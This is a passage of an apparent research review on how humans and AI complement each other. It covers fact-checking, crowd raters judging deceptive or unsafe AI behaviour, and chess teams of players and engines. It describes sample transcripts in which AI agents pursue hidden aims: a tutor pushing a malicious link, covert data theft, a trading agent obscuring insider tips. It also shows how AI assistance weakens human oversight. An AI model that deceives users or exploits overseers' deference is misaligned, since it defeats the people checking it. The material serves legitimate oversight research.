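An experienced rater may already know how to find the pages the AI finds, so its evidence may mostly repeat what she would have seen anyway. She also loses more accuracy by deferring to the AI than a less skilled rater would. On these sentences, an unassisted rater was about 7 points more accurate than the AI in the second wave and about 14 points more accurate in the third. Someone who copied the AI's verdict on a random 30% of them would have lost 2 points in the second wave and 4 in the third. The 4-point loss matches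 the one observed, although the study didn't measure how often people copied.

Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity is a "moving target" and that designers must keep adapting assistance to the people who use it. But in the third wave the researchers didn't control who had practised, and the better raters may have been more likely to return. Still, the third wave shows that the same AI's help on the same sentences can benefit one group of overseers and be useless to a more skilled group.

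### Support from other experiments

In this task, seeing the AI's conclusions and the reasons for them weakened people's independent judgement, but seeing only the evidence did not. The result comes from crowd workers and one AI system built on a model that is now more than two years old. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison between evidence alone and evidence with a verdict, but several have tested parts of it.

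*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier experiment with 80 crowd workers, compared a language model's explanations with search results. People were about equally accurate with either and worked faster with the explanations, but they over-relied on explanations that were wrong. Showing them arguments on both sides reduced the over-reliance but didn't make them significantly more accurate than search did. The debate format in the Google DeepMind study had a similar result.

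In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people answering factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from the model, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that more detailed advice had a similar effect on a different task. It raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 43.8% to 35.4%. People became more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was right. Their decisions still improved on average because the AI was right in 75% of trials.

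In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowd workers a claim to check, an AI's verdict, the AI's level of certainty, and two evidence documents they could open. Some participants also saw an explanation. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right, though they used them less when an explanation was available. Since everyone saw the verdict, the experiment can't show whether people would have judged better without it.

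In a pilot for the same study, people who were asked to decide whether a claim was true, with unlimited time, often read the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. People may therefore be able to resist an AI's verdict when they have enough time and are asked directly whether a claim is true, but the pilot involved only a handful of participants. Warren and colleagues then changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and set a limit of five minutes per claim.

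Two later studies across several kinds of task found much smaller benefits from routing: *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). Neither study tested showing people evidence without the AI's answers.

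## Human raters judging unsafe and deceptive AI behaviour

People judging whether an AI agent deceived its user may have little to go on except what the agent wrote and did, whereas fact-checkers can look claims up. Two studies, by Xu and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, tested whether people and AI complement each other on such judgements and on several other kinds of task. Rishub Jain, the first author of the fact-checking study, led both projects, so none of the three studies independently replicates another.

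### A small opportunity and a smaller gain

Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, web search, long texts, logic puzzles and deception. For deception, they used 306 transcripts of AI systems, some of which had a hidden aim. In one transcript, an AI tutor gives gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. Raters had to decide whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious.

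The AI judge was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. It answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer as its judgement. The human answer was the majority vote of three crowd workers from a pool of 420. The researchers dropped one source on which the AI was almost perfect and used part of the rest to set routing rules, which left 952 test questions.

The AI was right on 68.9% of these questions and the human majority on 49.9%. The human majority was right and the AI wrong on 85 questions, an opportunity of 8.9%, so the best-choice ceiling was 77.8%. Routing by confidence reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain over the AI alone from chance. The 8.9% may understate the opportunity, because the instructions let "unassisted" raters consult AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively.

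Only 9 of the 85 questions were passed to people. The AI's average confidence was 65% on these questions and 77% on those that only it got right, so no confidence threshold could separate the two groups well. On the deception transcripts, its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. These transcripts made up 19% of the test questions but a third of the opportunity.

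The researchers then tested AI assistance on 122 test questions where the AI was least confident. When raters saw its two most likely answers with brief explanations, the accuracy of individual raters rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The accuracy of the majority vote rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%. Most of the individual gain came from adopting correct suggestions. Individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% where the AI was right, but only from 19.3% to 24.6% where it was wrong, which was not a significant change. Raters adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% when it was wrong.

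In a second method, the AI divided each question into subtasks, people answered the ones it was unsure about, and the AI assembled the final answer. This helped with factual questions that required several look-ups, but it never produced a correct majority answer on the 17 deception transcripts. People can't correct a judgement that the AI leaves out of the subtasks. For the gardening conversation, the AI generated ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and cats, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

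### The opportunity in safety tasks

Shi and colleagues assembled a larger set of 3,957 items from eight datasets. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowd workers, with three judgements per item without help and three with each of two kinds of AI assistance. The committee's answer is the most common answer among the three raters.

| Dataset | Items | What the rater judges |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | 1,227 | Which proposed answers to a question about a culture are true |
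| Attune | 800 | Which of two chatbot replies the original user preferred |
| SafeAgentBench | 640 | Whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse |
| Liar's Bench | 464 | Whether an AI assistant's final message is deceptive |
| BBEH-Safety | 300 | Reasoning questions, such as puzzles about who is lying |
| FACTS | 300 | Factual questions that require web search |
| Diff-Aware | 120 | Questions on bias and fairness, from legal and medical sources |
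| SHADE-Arena | 106 | Whether an AI agent is secretly pursuing a harmful task |

Only the items from SafeAgentBench, Liar's Bench and SHADE-Arena, about 31% of the total, are directly about unsafe or deceptive behaviour. The rest test skills that an overseer also needs, such as checking facts and comparing answers.

Some of the answer keys are questionable. The key for SHADE-Arena appears to record whether an agent's sabotage succeeded, so an agent that tried and failed would count as innocent. In one transcript, Shi and colleagues found the data theft that a model had described, although the model's verdict was wrong according to the key. In Attune, the original users saw the whole conversation when they chose their preferred reply, but the raters saw only part of it.

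The researchers compared the committees with two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For Sonnet and unassisted committees, the results were:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

*Shares of all 3,957 items. The shares for "both right" and "both wrong" follow from the others.*

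The best-choice ceiling is therefore 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%, well above either partner's accuracy alone. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 0.375 × 0.347 = 13% of items instead of 22%, and the ceiling would have been 87%. With Gemini instead of Sonnet, the opportunity was 13.2% and the ceiling was 76.6%.

These figures don't estimate how often people can correct AI in general, because the researchers selected datasets on which both people and AI make mistakes. They reviewed more than forty candidates and most often excluded a dataset because a model was already close to perfect on it. For example, a model scored 95.8% on a dataset about finding hidden flaws in code, so people could have corrected at most 4.2% of the items.

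### People compared with a second model

An overseer could also be another AI. On the held-out items, which the researchers had not used to set routing rules, Sonnet's errors correlated with Gemini's at 0.60, while a model's errors correlated with a human committee's at 0.41. (Shi and colleagues use φ, the ordinary correlation between two records of right and wrong answers, which nearly equals κ when the two judges are about equally accurate.) The best-choice ceiling was 74.9% for the two models together and 78.1% to 79.1% for a model with a committee. The committees were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

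Other studies find that models make similar mistakes to one another. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), four AI models and a group of people tried to detect synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. The correlation between any two models' records of right and wrong answers was 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between human forecasters.

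*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models' errors overlap more when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. If that trend continues, a second AI will become a less independent check as models improve. Separately, AI judges tend to favour models similar to themselves. A person's errors may stay more distinctive, but this helps only while people still get some cases right that the AI gets wrong.

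Human committees were more cautious than Sonnet about robots but less suspicious of AI trading agents reporting to a manager. On household robot tasks that named specific objects and actions, committees correctly refused 48 dangerous tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused 2 that committees accepted. On the safe tasks, committees wrongly refused 15 that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet wrongly refused 1 that committees accepted. On the trading reports, Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that committees had cleared, and committees wrongly flagged 2 that Sonnet had cleared. Sonnet also caught 4 deceptive reports that committees missed.

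### Fewer corrections after seeing the AI's output

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In the first, Sonnet gave raters up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's confidence to discourage raters from defaulting to its top answer.

The second was a revised form of subtask delegation. Gemini stated the overall question, divided it into subtasks and explained how each one mattered to it, which Xu and colleagues' version did not do. Gemini filled in the answers it was confident about, and the rater could edit these and had to supply the rest. It then either broke down what remained unresolved or drafted a final answer for the rater to review.

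| AI and type of assistance | Committee accuracy, all items | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no help | 62.5% | 76% | 36.7% |
| Sonnet, candidate answers | 61.7% | 84% | 20.6% |
| Gemini, no help | 62.5% | 78% | 36.2% |
| Gemini, subtask delegation | 64.5% | 89% | 21.8% |

*From Shi and colleagues. The "no help" rows describe the same human answers, divided according to each model's errors. The rounded figures follow from the others.*

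Candidate answers barely changed overall accuracy, and subtask delegation raised it slightly. But both kinds of assistance greatly reduced the share of the AI's mistakes that committees corrected. With candidate answers, the share of items that Sonnet got wrong and committees got right fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, which lowers the best-choice ceiling with Sonnet from 78.0% to about 72.4%. The committees' error correlation with Sonnet rose from about 0.39 to 0.62. With subtask delegation, their error correlation with Gemini rose from about 0.41 to 0.68. After assistance, people's errors overlapped with the AI's at least as much as the two models' errors did with each other.

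Assistance also made committees less accurate at judging unsafe household-robot plans that were described in detail. Unassisted committees judged 89.7% of these plans correctly, compared with 81.2% when given candidate answers and 84.9% with subtask delegation. Assisted committees were more accurate on safe plans, so assistance seems to have made them more willing to approve plans of both kinds. Both methods helped a lot on some other tasks, raising accuracy by more than 30 points on the bias and fairness questions, where people did poorly alone.

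Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, because they ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people made all the unassisted judgements on household robots. Still, a difference in ability between the groups probably doesn't explain the results. Weaker raters should have done worse whether the AI was right or wrong, but the assisted groups did better where it was right and worse only where it was wrong. Both methods produced this pattern, so assistance probably did reduce corrections, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

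Web search also complicates the comparison, because on FACTS and CulturalBench, Sonnet and Gemini could search the web when used for scoring but not when helping the raters. This may explain much of the 26-point fall in accuracy on FACTS among committees that saw candidate answers. It can't explain most of the overall result, because only about 4% of Sonnet's errors were on FACTS.

Xu and colleagues did not find a similar loss. Their raters did slightly better with help even where the AI was wrong. But they tested assistance only on questions that were difficult for the AI, and unassisted raters corrected just 19.3% of its errors on those questions, so assistance could not have lowered their accuracy much. Jain and colleagues did find a loss among fact-checkers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. All these raters were crowd workers. Experts might have rejected the AI's mistakes more often,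 or they might have lost more accuracy by deferring because they knew more themselves.

### How raters picked up the AI's mistakes

Raters who saw several candidate answers could reject Sonnet's top-ranked one, but they seldom did so when it was wrong. When the top candidate was wrong and another was correct, only 11% of the raters who picked one of the candidates chose the correct one on Liar's Bench, and 16% on Attune. Guessing would have been right about half the time, because both datasets ask for a choice between two answers. Raters couldn't see which candidate Sonnet ranked first, but its rationale for that candidate may have been more persuasive.

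One item from Liar's Bench concerns a trading agent that buys shares after repeated insider tips. The agent tells its manager that it considered the tips but did not act directly on them. The answer key classes this as honest because the message discloses the role of the tips, and all three unassisted raters agreed. Three other raters saw Sonnet's candidate arguments for each answer. The argument for "deceptive" was that the agent "attempts to obscure the true basis for the trade", and the argument for "honest" was that it had made a partial disclosure. All three of these raters chose "deceptive", contrary to the answer key, and they were less confident on average than the unassisted raters.

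Subtask delegation was meant to save human effort for the uncertain parts of an item, but the AI was rarely uncertain. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so the raters were mostly reviewing its work. They could change any answer, but the subtasks could still lead them towards a conclusion. In one comparison of two chatbot replies, the subtasks were to judge which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy and detail, and then which was better overall. For both, Gemini chose the reply that the original user had rejected. All three unassisted raters had chosen the other reply, but all three assisted raters agreed with Gemini, and they generally took longer to decide. Working through the subtasks did not give them an independent check on Gemini's judgement, because every step reflected the same preference.

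Raters who see the same AI's output may also make more of the same mistakes, which would make voting less effective. On FACTS, individual raters were right about 71% of the time both without help and with subtask delegation. A vote of three raised this to 80.4% without help but only to 76.7% with delegation. On CulturalBench, voting added about 11 points to individual accuracy without help and about 4 or 5 with either kind of assistance. The smaller gains suggest that assisted raters shared more mistakes, though Shi and colleagues did not test this, and differences in the answer forms may have contributed on CulturalBench.

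In the terms of the argument for conflict, these raters pooled conclusions with the AI, but the results don't show that they came to share its task model. The raters saw the AI's answers and reasons for particular items. The researchers didn't test whether the raters later judged new items differently without help, or measure how either side represented the tasks. The experiment shows that exposure to an AI's answers can make human errors more like the AI's, but it doesn't support the premise that shared representations have this effect.

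Neither Sonnet nor Gemini saw the other's answers, so copying can't explain their similarity. Similar training is a likely explanation, which would make this a case of convergence. Copying and convergence produced a similar overlap in errors here, but copying is easier to prevent. A rater who records a judgement before seeing the AI's output can't have copied that judgement, even if she later changes her mind. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this procedure and evidence-only assistance, which avoided over-reliance in the fact-checking study.

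### Why routing recovered so little

Unassisted committees preserved most of the potential gain from combining human and AI judgements. When a committee and Sonnet disagreed, Sonnet was right only 55% of the time, so a routing rule that chose the correct answer slightly more often than that in these cases would beat Sonnet alone.

Shi and colleagues tried rules based on the AI's confidence, on which side was more confident, and on statistical predictions of who would be right. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test items for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better partner alone. The best rule for unassisted committees and Sonnet reached 68.0% accuracy across the whole held-out set, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and a ceiling of 79.1%. The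 two factual datasets contributed about 30 additional correct answers, and gains and losses on the other six roughly cancelled out.

Confidence was only a moderate guide to which answers were right. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, where 0.5 is chance. The committees' confidence, which the researchers measured by how much the raters agreed, had an AUC of 0.64. Rescaling brought stated confidence closer to accuracy on average but did not reliably make it better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

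Knowing that the AI is unsure is also not enough, because people may be even less reliable on the same item. When at least two of Sonnet's five answers to a CulturalBench question differed from its most common answer, people were right in 33 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 17. On the reasoning questions in BBEH-Safety, Sonnet was right in 17 and people in 11.

Routing by confidence fails most clearly when a model repeats the same mistake. On 39 of the unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times while the committee was unanimously right. The rule treated this as a tie and used the AI's answer. Across SafeAgentBench, Liar's Bench and SHADE-Arena, this rule and two versions of a rule based on the question's content all missed the same corrections, about 59% of those available from humans, compared with only 3% or 4% across the other five datasets.

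The content rules described in writing what people and the AI were each good at. Xu and colleagues had found that people tended to catch AI systems that manipulated users socially, for example to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI rater caught technical threats such as suspicious links. Shi and colleagues turned this and similar findings into instructions that GPT-5.4-mini used to assign each question to a person or an AI. Averaged across the datasets, this method scored about one point below the AI alone, which was not a significant difference. GPT-5.4-mini also applied the instructions inconsistently. Adding examples to them made it reassign 20 of 54 logic puzzles, because it now described the same puzzles as a different kind of task. Even correct rules about who is good at what may not fit new tasks, and they don't help if the model assigning the tasks can't recognise which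 rule applies.

Better directories may still be possible. On CulturalBench, people were right in 96 of the 119 disagreements where Sonnet had marked several answers as true, while Sonnet was right in 133 of the 153 where it had marked exactly one. Siding with people in the first case and Sonnet in the second would settle about 84% of those disagreements correctly and raise accuracy by about 6 points, compared with 1.5 points for the best confidence rule. However, the researchers noticed this pattern in the same data, and it depends on a quirk of the test, since 93% of its questions have exactly one true answer.

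Routing can't undo the harm that assistance does to human judgement. A rule that already uses the AI's answer on 60% to 70% of items gains little when raters agree more often with the AI's correct answers, but it loses accuracy when they stop correcting the AI's errors. On items that the AI got wrong, a hybrid of Sonnet and an individual rater was 7.2 points less accurate if the rater had seen the candidate answers. The loss with subtask delegation was 1.7 points, which may be due to chance, but delegation also made raters more confident, so the rule chose their answers more often. The AI's confidence on the trading agent's report was low enough for a router to send the item to people. Unassisted raters would have corrected the AI's mistake, but the assisted raters had already adopted it.

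## Chess players and engines far stronger than they are

In the safety tasks, people and AI models were about equally accurate. Chess shows what happens to a partnership when one side becomes much stronger than the other. Chess programs, known as engines, went from losing to the world champion to beating him decisively in about ten years, and players tried working with them throughout that period. A chess team can also be judged by whether it wins its games, without relying on a disputed answer key.

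### Players and engines as teams

The world champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996 and lost a rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. He then proposed "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine during the game but decides the moves. Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played the first match in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each had an hour per game and used the engine Fritz 5, and the match ended 3–3. Kasparov said afterwards that in this form of chess the game is over once someone has a won position, presumably because a player with an engine rarely fails to win from there.

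Players typically made a strategic plan, had the engine check the moves they were considering for blunders, and used their own judgement when it rated several moves as equal. People could contribute because engines of the time calculated accurately but not very far ahead. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew a match against the engine Deep Fritz, winning two games by playing quietly for long-term advantages that lay beyond its search.

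Starting in 2005, online "freestyle" tournaments let people enter with any combination of players and programs. Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, two amateurs skilled at using chess software, won the first big event. Many observers had expected grandmasters, who hold the highest chess title, to win.

Their success seems to reflect a broader pattern. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same people's results in ordinary tournaments, human-engine tournaments and engine tournaments. Success with engines depended on a separate ability to work with them, rather than on the person's chess ability or the engine alone. This ability was unrelated to ordinary chess skill or even negatively related to it. One possible reason for a negative relation is that strong players override the engine too often. Chess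 skill depends mostly on the task model, while knowing when to believe an engine is part of the team model, so these players could gain from a better team model without judging positions any better themselves.

### When the human stopped helping

Engines on ordinary computers won decisive matches against top players in 2005 and 2006. Kramnik's 2006 loss was the last major match between a top player and an engine. But a person who would lose to an engine can still improve its play by correcting a few of its moves, and human-engine teams kept winning freestyle tournaments after 2006.

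The end of this advantage is hard to date. In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others thought it was becoming hard to see much benefit in adding a person to an engine. In a 2017 freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, an engine finished first and the best human-engine team third. Kasparov still maintained that year that a team with a suitable operator could beat the strongest machines. The tournament can't settle the matter because the entrants may have used different engines and hardware. A fair test would enter the same engine on the same hardware with and without an operator.

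The advantage would disappear even if engines still made mistakes. Suppose an engine chooses a bad move once in 100 and a game lasts 40 moves, so an average game has 0.4 mistakes to correct. A person who overrides the engine twice a game and catches every mistake will still replace four sound moves for every bad one. Some of the replacements will be just as good, but against a strong opponent a single weaker move can lose the game. The cue model of the doctor and the AI predicts this shift from assistance to automation.

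### Engines built for a weaker partner

A person may have to make some of the decisions even when the AI would do better alone, for instance because a driver must be able to take over from a car. The AI then needs to leave that person in a situation they can handle. Strong chess engines often don't do this, and players who follow an engine's recommendation may reach a position that would be excellent if the engine kept playing but that they can't play themselves.

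Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, built engines to avoid this. They tested them in two games in which a strong "senior" and a weak "junior" play as a team against another such pair:

- In the tag-team game, a coin toss before every move decides whether the senior or the junior plays it. The partners can't consult each other.
- In "hand and brain", a variant that people also play, the senior names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior decides which knight to move and where.

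The junior was Maia, a program trained on tens of millions of games to predict the moves of human players at a given level. Most tests used the version based on players rated 1100 on the website Lichess, who are better than only about 20% of its users. The standard senior was Leela, an open-source engine modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero. Leela chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, guided by a neural network that evaluates positions and suggests moves. The researchers limited this search to save time, but they estimate that Leela was still stronger than any human.

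They then built three other seniors that take the junior into account in different ways. The "tree" engine adds a search to Maia and contains no strong engine. It looks ahead using only Maia's predictions and evaluations of positions, so it searches the continuations a weak player would probably choose.

The "expector" uses Leela's judgement but averages over what the other players might do. In the tag-team game, it looks two turns ahead and considers the four equally likely ways the coins could fall. It chooses the move $m$ with the largest value of

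$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{s} w(m,s)$$

where $s$ is one of the four sequences of coin tosses and $w(m,s)$ is the estimated chance of winning if that sequence occurs. Suppose, in a simplified case with one toss, that a sharp attack wins 60% of the time if the senior plays the next move and 30% if the junior does, while a quieter move wins 55% and 45% of the time. Leela would prefer the attack. The expector would choose the quieter move, because its average is 50% and the attack's is 45%. In hand and brain, the expector similarly names the type of piece with the best average result over the moves Maia might make with it.

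The "attuned" engine is a version of Leela trained further on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia. It learns from games in which a junior keeps intervening, and never explicitly calculates what the junior will do.

| Senior partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | about 56% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | about 55% | 12.5% |
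| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

*Share of points, from Hamade and colleagues, with a draw counting as half. In the team games, Leela led the opposing team and both juniors were Maia. The last column uses the tag-team versions of the expector and the attuned engine.*

All three engines beat teams led by Leela, although Leela easily beat each engine in ordinary chess. The tree engine, for example, scored 60% in hand and brain but almost nothing against Leela directly.

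It was not enough for a senior to be weak and similar to its junior, as the last row shows. In hand and brain, a team with a second Maia as senior did worse than one Maia playing alone, which had no partner to disagree with and scored 40% against Leela and its junior. A senior therefore has to judge or calculate better than its partner as well as predict what the partner will do.

These teams were not complementary by the usual definition, because Leela playing every move itself would presumably beat any of them. The experiment compares them with teams led by Leela, not with Leela alone, so it shows which AI is the better partner when the weaker player has to take part, but it gives no reason to involve that player.

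### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

Hamade and colleagues measured each move by how much it reduced the team's chance of winning. In the tag-team games, the expector lost 0.21 percentage points more per move than Leela, but its junior lost 0.84 points less per move than Leela's junior. The expector's effect on the two juniors therefore outweighed the lower quality of its own moves.

Part of that effect came from making the game harder for the opposing junior. A senior can leave its partner an easy position or leave the opposing junior a confusing one, and both widen the gap between the juniors. The researchers separated these strategies by building two restricted versions of the expector. One tried only to trick the opposing junior and scored 62.5%. The other chose moves to help its own junior, assuming that Leela would always reply for the opponents, and scored 57%. Both versions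 beat Leela's team, which shows that helping a partner also contributed, though less than tricking an opponent.

The other engines helped less directly. The attuned engine showed no sign of improving its junior's next move. It seems to have gained mainly by steering the game over many moves towards positions that suited its team. In hand and brain, the tree engine caused its junior to play moves that were on average 0.2 points worse than those the junior would have chosen freely. It still won, apparently because its choices led the opposing team into mistakes.

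The partners also agreed more often. In hand and brain, Leela and its junior preferred the same move 44% of the time, compared with 60% for the tree engine and its junior. But complete agreement would have deprived the team of a stronger partner's corrections, as the example of Maia alone shows.

The attuned engine benefited from a little convergence with its weaker partner. Its training included the junior's moves as well as Leela's, so it learned to consider moves that a weak player would make. A version trained only on Leela's moves was much stronger in ordinary chess, scoring 36.5% against Leela, but it scored 52% in the tag-team game, compared with 55% for the standard version. Hamade and colleagues suspect that training on the junior's moves improved the standard version's search by including continuations the junior might play. If they are right, learning the weaker player's habits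 helped because it let the engine predict its partner, even though it made the engine's own chess worse.

### Whether someone else can take over

These games also test whether people can follow what an AI is doing. According to Hamade and colleagues, a powerful agent's actions are interpretable if and only if a weaker agent can find an effective way to continue from them. Their test doesn't require an explanation, which suits chess because some good moves may have no short one. The weaker agent's task resembles that of a driver who must take over a car with little warning.

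The expector is a fairly pure test of compatible representations because it keeps Leela's way of judging positions and adds a separate model of its partner, the junior. The stronger partner does all the adapting, and the junior doesn't have to learn anything about Leela. When a person works with a system they can't fully understand, this may be more realistic than expecting them to learn to judge as the AI does.

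The test is less useful for an overseer who must decide whether the AI's actions were good. Maia can play well from a position without being able to tell whether the senior's previous move was a mistake. Similarly, a person could smoothly take over driving a car without noticing that it was heading to the wrong place. The team's score is also an imperfect measure of whether the junior can take over, because a senior can raise it by tricking the opponents. The version of the expector built only to help its partner fits the definition better.

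How well an engine suits its partner also depends on whom it was built for. The researchers tried several other juniors:

- Engines built for a version of Maia that imitates players rated 1900 also worked with the 1100 version. Those built for the 1100 version sometimes lost with the stronger junior. The tree engine, for example, fell to 41.5% in the tag-team game. Hamade and colleagues suspect that these engines took risks to set traps which the stronger juniors avoided.
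- For models of 23 individual players, the researchers used an expector built for the general version of Maia closest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it was clearly ahead in 18 cases and inconclusive in the other 5.
- For a weakened version of the engine Stockfish, which was as strong as the 1100 Maia but played very differently, the expector and attuned engines built for Maia both scored only 44%.

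An AI may therefore need to know how its partner plays as well as how strong the partner is. A general model of players at about the right level was enough to help most of the imitated individuals, though it helped much less than a model of the exact partner did.

No human played in these experiments, and Hamade and colleagues leave trials with people to future work. Maia imitates human moves, but it never gets tired, loses confidence or changes its style when it gets a strange partner. People could also learn the senior's habits, which might make the partnership better than it was in the simulations. Human games of hand and brain offer some anecdotal support. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he names the piece for a weaker partner, he often has in mind a move that isn't the best but suits that partner.

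### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

A stronger partner can also teach the weaker one. AlphaZero is well suited to this because it learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and its network's representations, so two learners can evidently develop similar representations just by mastering the same task.

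Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for what the network knows that people don't. Their study, which first appeared as a preprint in 2023, treats a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, the thousands of numbers it computes for each position. The procedure had four stages:

1. The researchers chose positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. One was 75 points stronger on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess, which corresponds to scoring about 61% against the other. Ideas that separate these versions are likely to be ones that AlphaZero learned late in training.
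2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from its own search. They looked for a direction $v$ that uses as few of the numbers as possible and satisfies $v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-}$ at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity along the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ its activity along a worse one. In effect, $v$ measures something that AlphaZero's plan brings about. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.
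3. They tested whether each concept was teachable, using an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. The student had to start by agreeing with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. After training on some of these positions, it had to do better on others it had not seen.
4. They tested whether each concept was new by trying to rebuild its direction from patterns in the network's activity, first for AlphaZero's games and then for games between grandmasters. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match.

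The method required no human labels, since AlphaZero's own search supplied the good and bad examples. The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and the novelty stage removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000. Many of the rejected candidates represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the high rejection rate doesn't mean that most of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable.

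The novelty and teachability filters are both imprecise. The novelty score compares AlphaZero's games with recorded human games, but people may know ideas that they rarely get to use. The score also relies on AlphaZero's network to represent the human games, and that network could miss distinctions that matter to people. In the teachability test, a student network trained on examples of a concept improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But it also improved more on the random positions, so the examples may have been better training data for chess in general, as well as for the particular concept.

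### Four grandmasters and their puzzles

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles. Each player studied a different set of three or four concepts. For each concept, they tried to find the best move in four positions, saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those positions, and then tried new positions illustrating the same concept. They were given no names or explanations for the concepts and had to learn from examples, much as chess students learn from puzzles.

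In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square, as general principles recommend. AlphaZero reached the same square in two moves. It first placed the bishop where Black would probably push a pawn to drive it away, and that pawn move slightly weakened the Black king's defences. This let AlphaZero later sacrifice its queen for a knight and a bishop. The usual count values the queen at 9 points and the two pieces at 6, and the sacrifice would have lost if Black had not pushed the pawn. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four positions and two of the four new ones.

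| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

*From Schut and colleagues. The totals follow from the individual results.*

All four players improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven times its standard error. The evidence looks much weaker if each concept counts as one observation. Eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average gain is at most 2.7 times its standard error.

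The grandmaster experiment also lacked a control group. The student network's control was training on random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the concepts tested afterwards. The players may simply have learned to expect strange, patient moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that such priming is possible, though they think it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. They also mention overthinking and differences in puzzle difficulty, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

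The players' comments suggest that they understood at least some of the ideas they saw. They called them "clever" and "something new", and one described a plan as useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn to associate certain principles with particular kinds of position, while AlphaZero is freer to apply an idea where a trained player wouldn't consider it. AlphaZero's plans often combined familiar ideas in a new way. People may therefore have lacked a sense of when to use an idea more than knowledge of the idea itself.

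### Whether teaching uses up the difference

A puzzle counted as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so the rise from 25% to 47% also means the grandmasters agreed with the AI more often, on new positions and without its help. This is much closer to convergence on one task model than anything the safety raters showed, because the raters only judged items for which they could already see the AI's answers.

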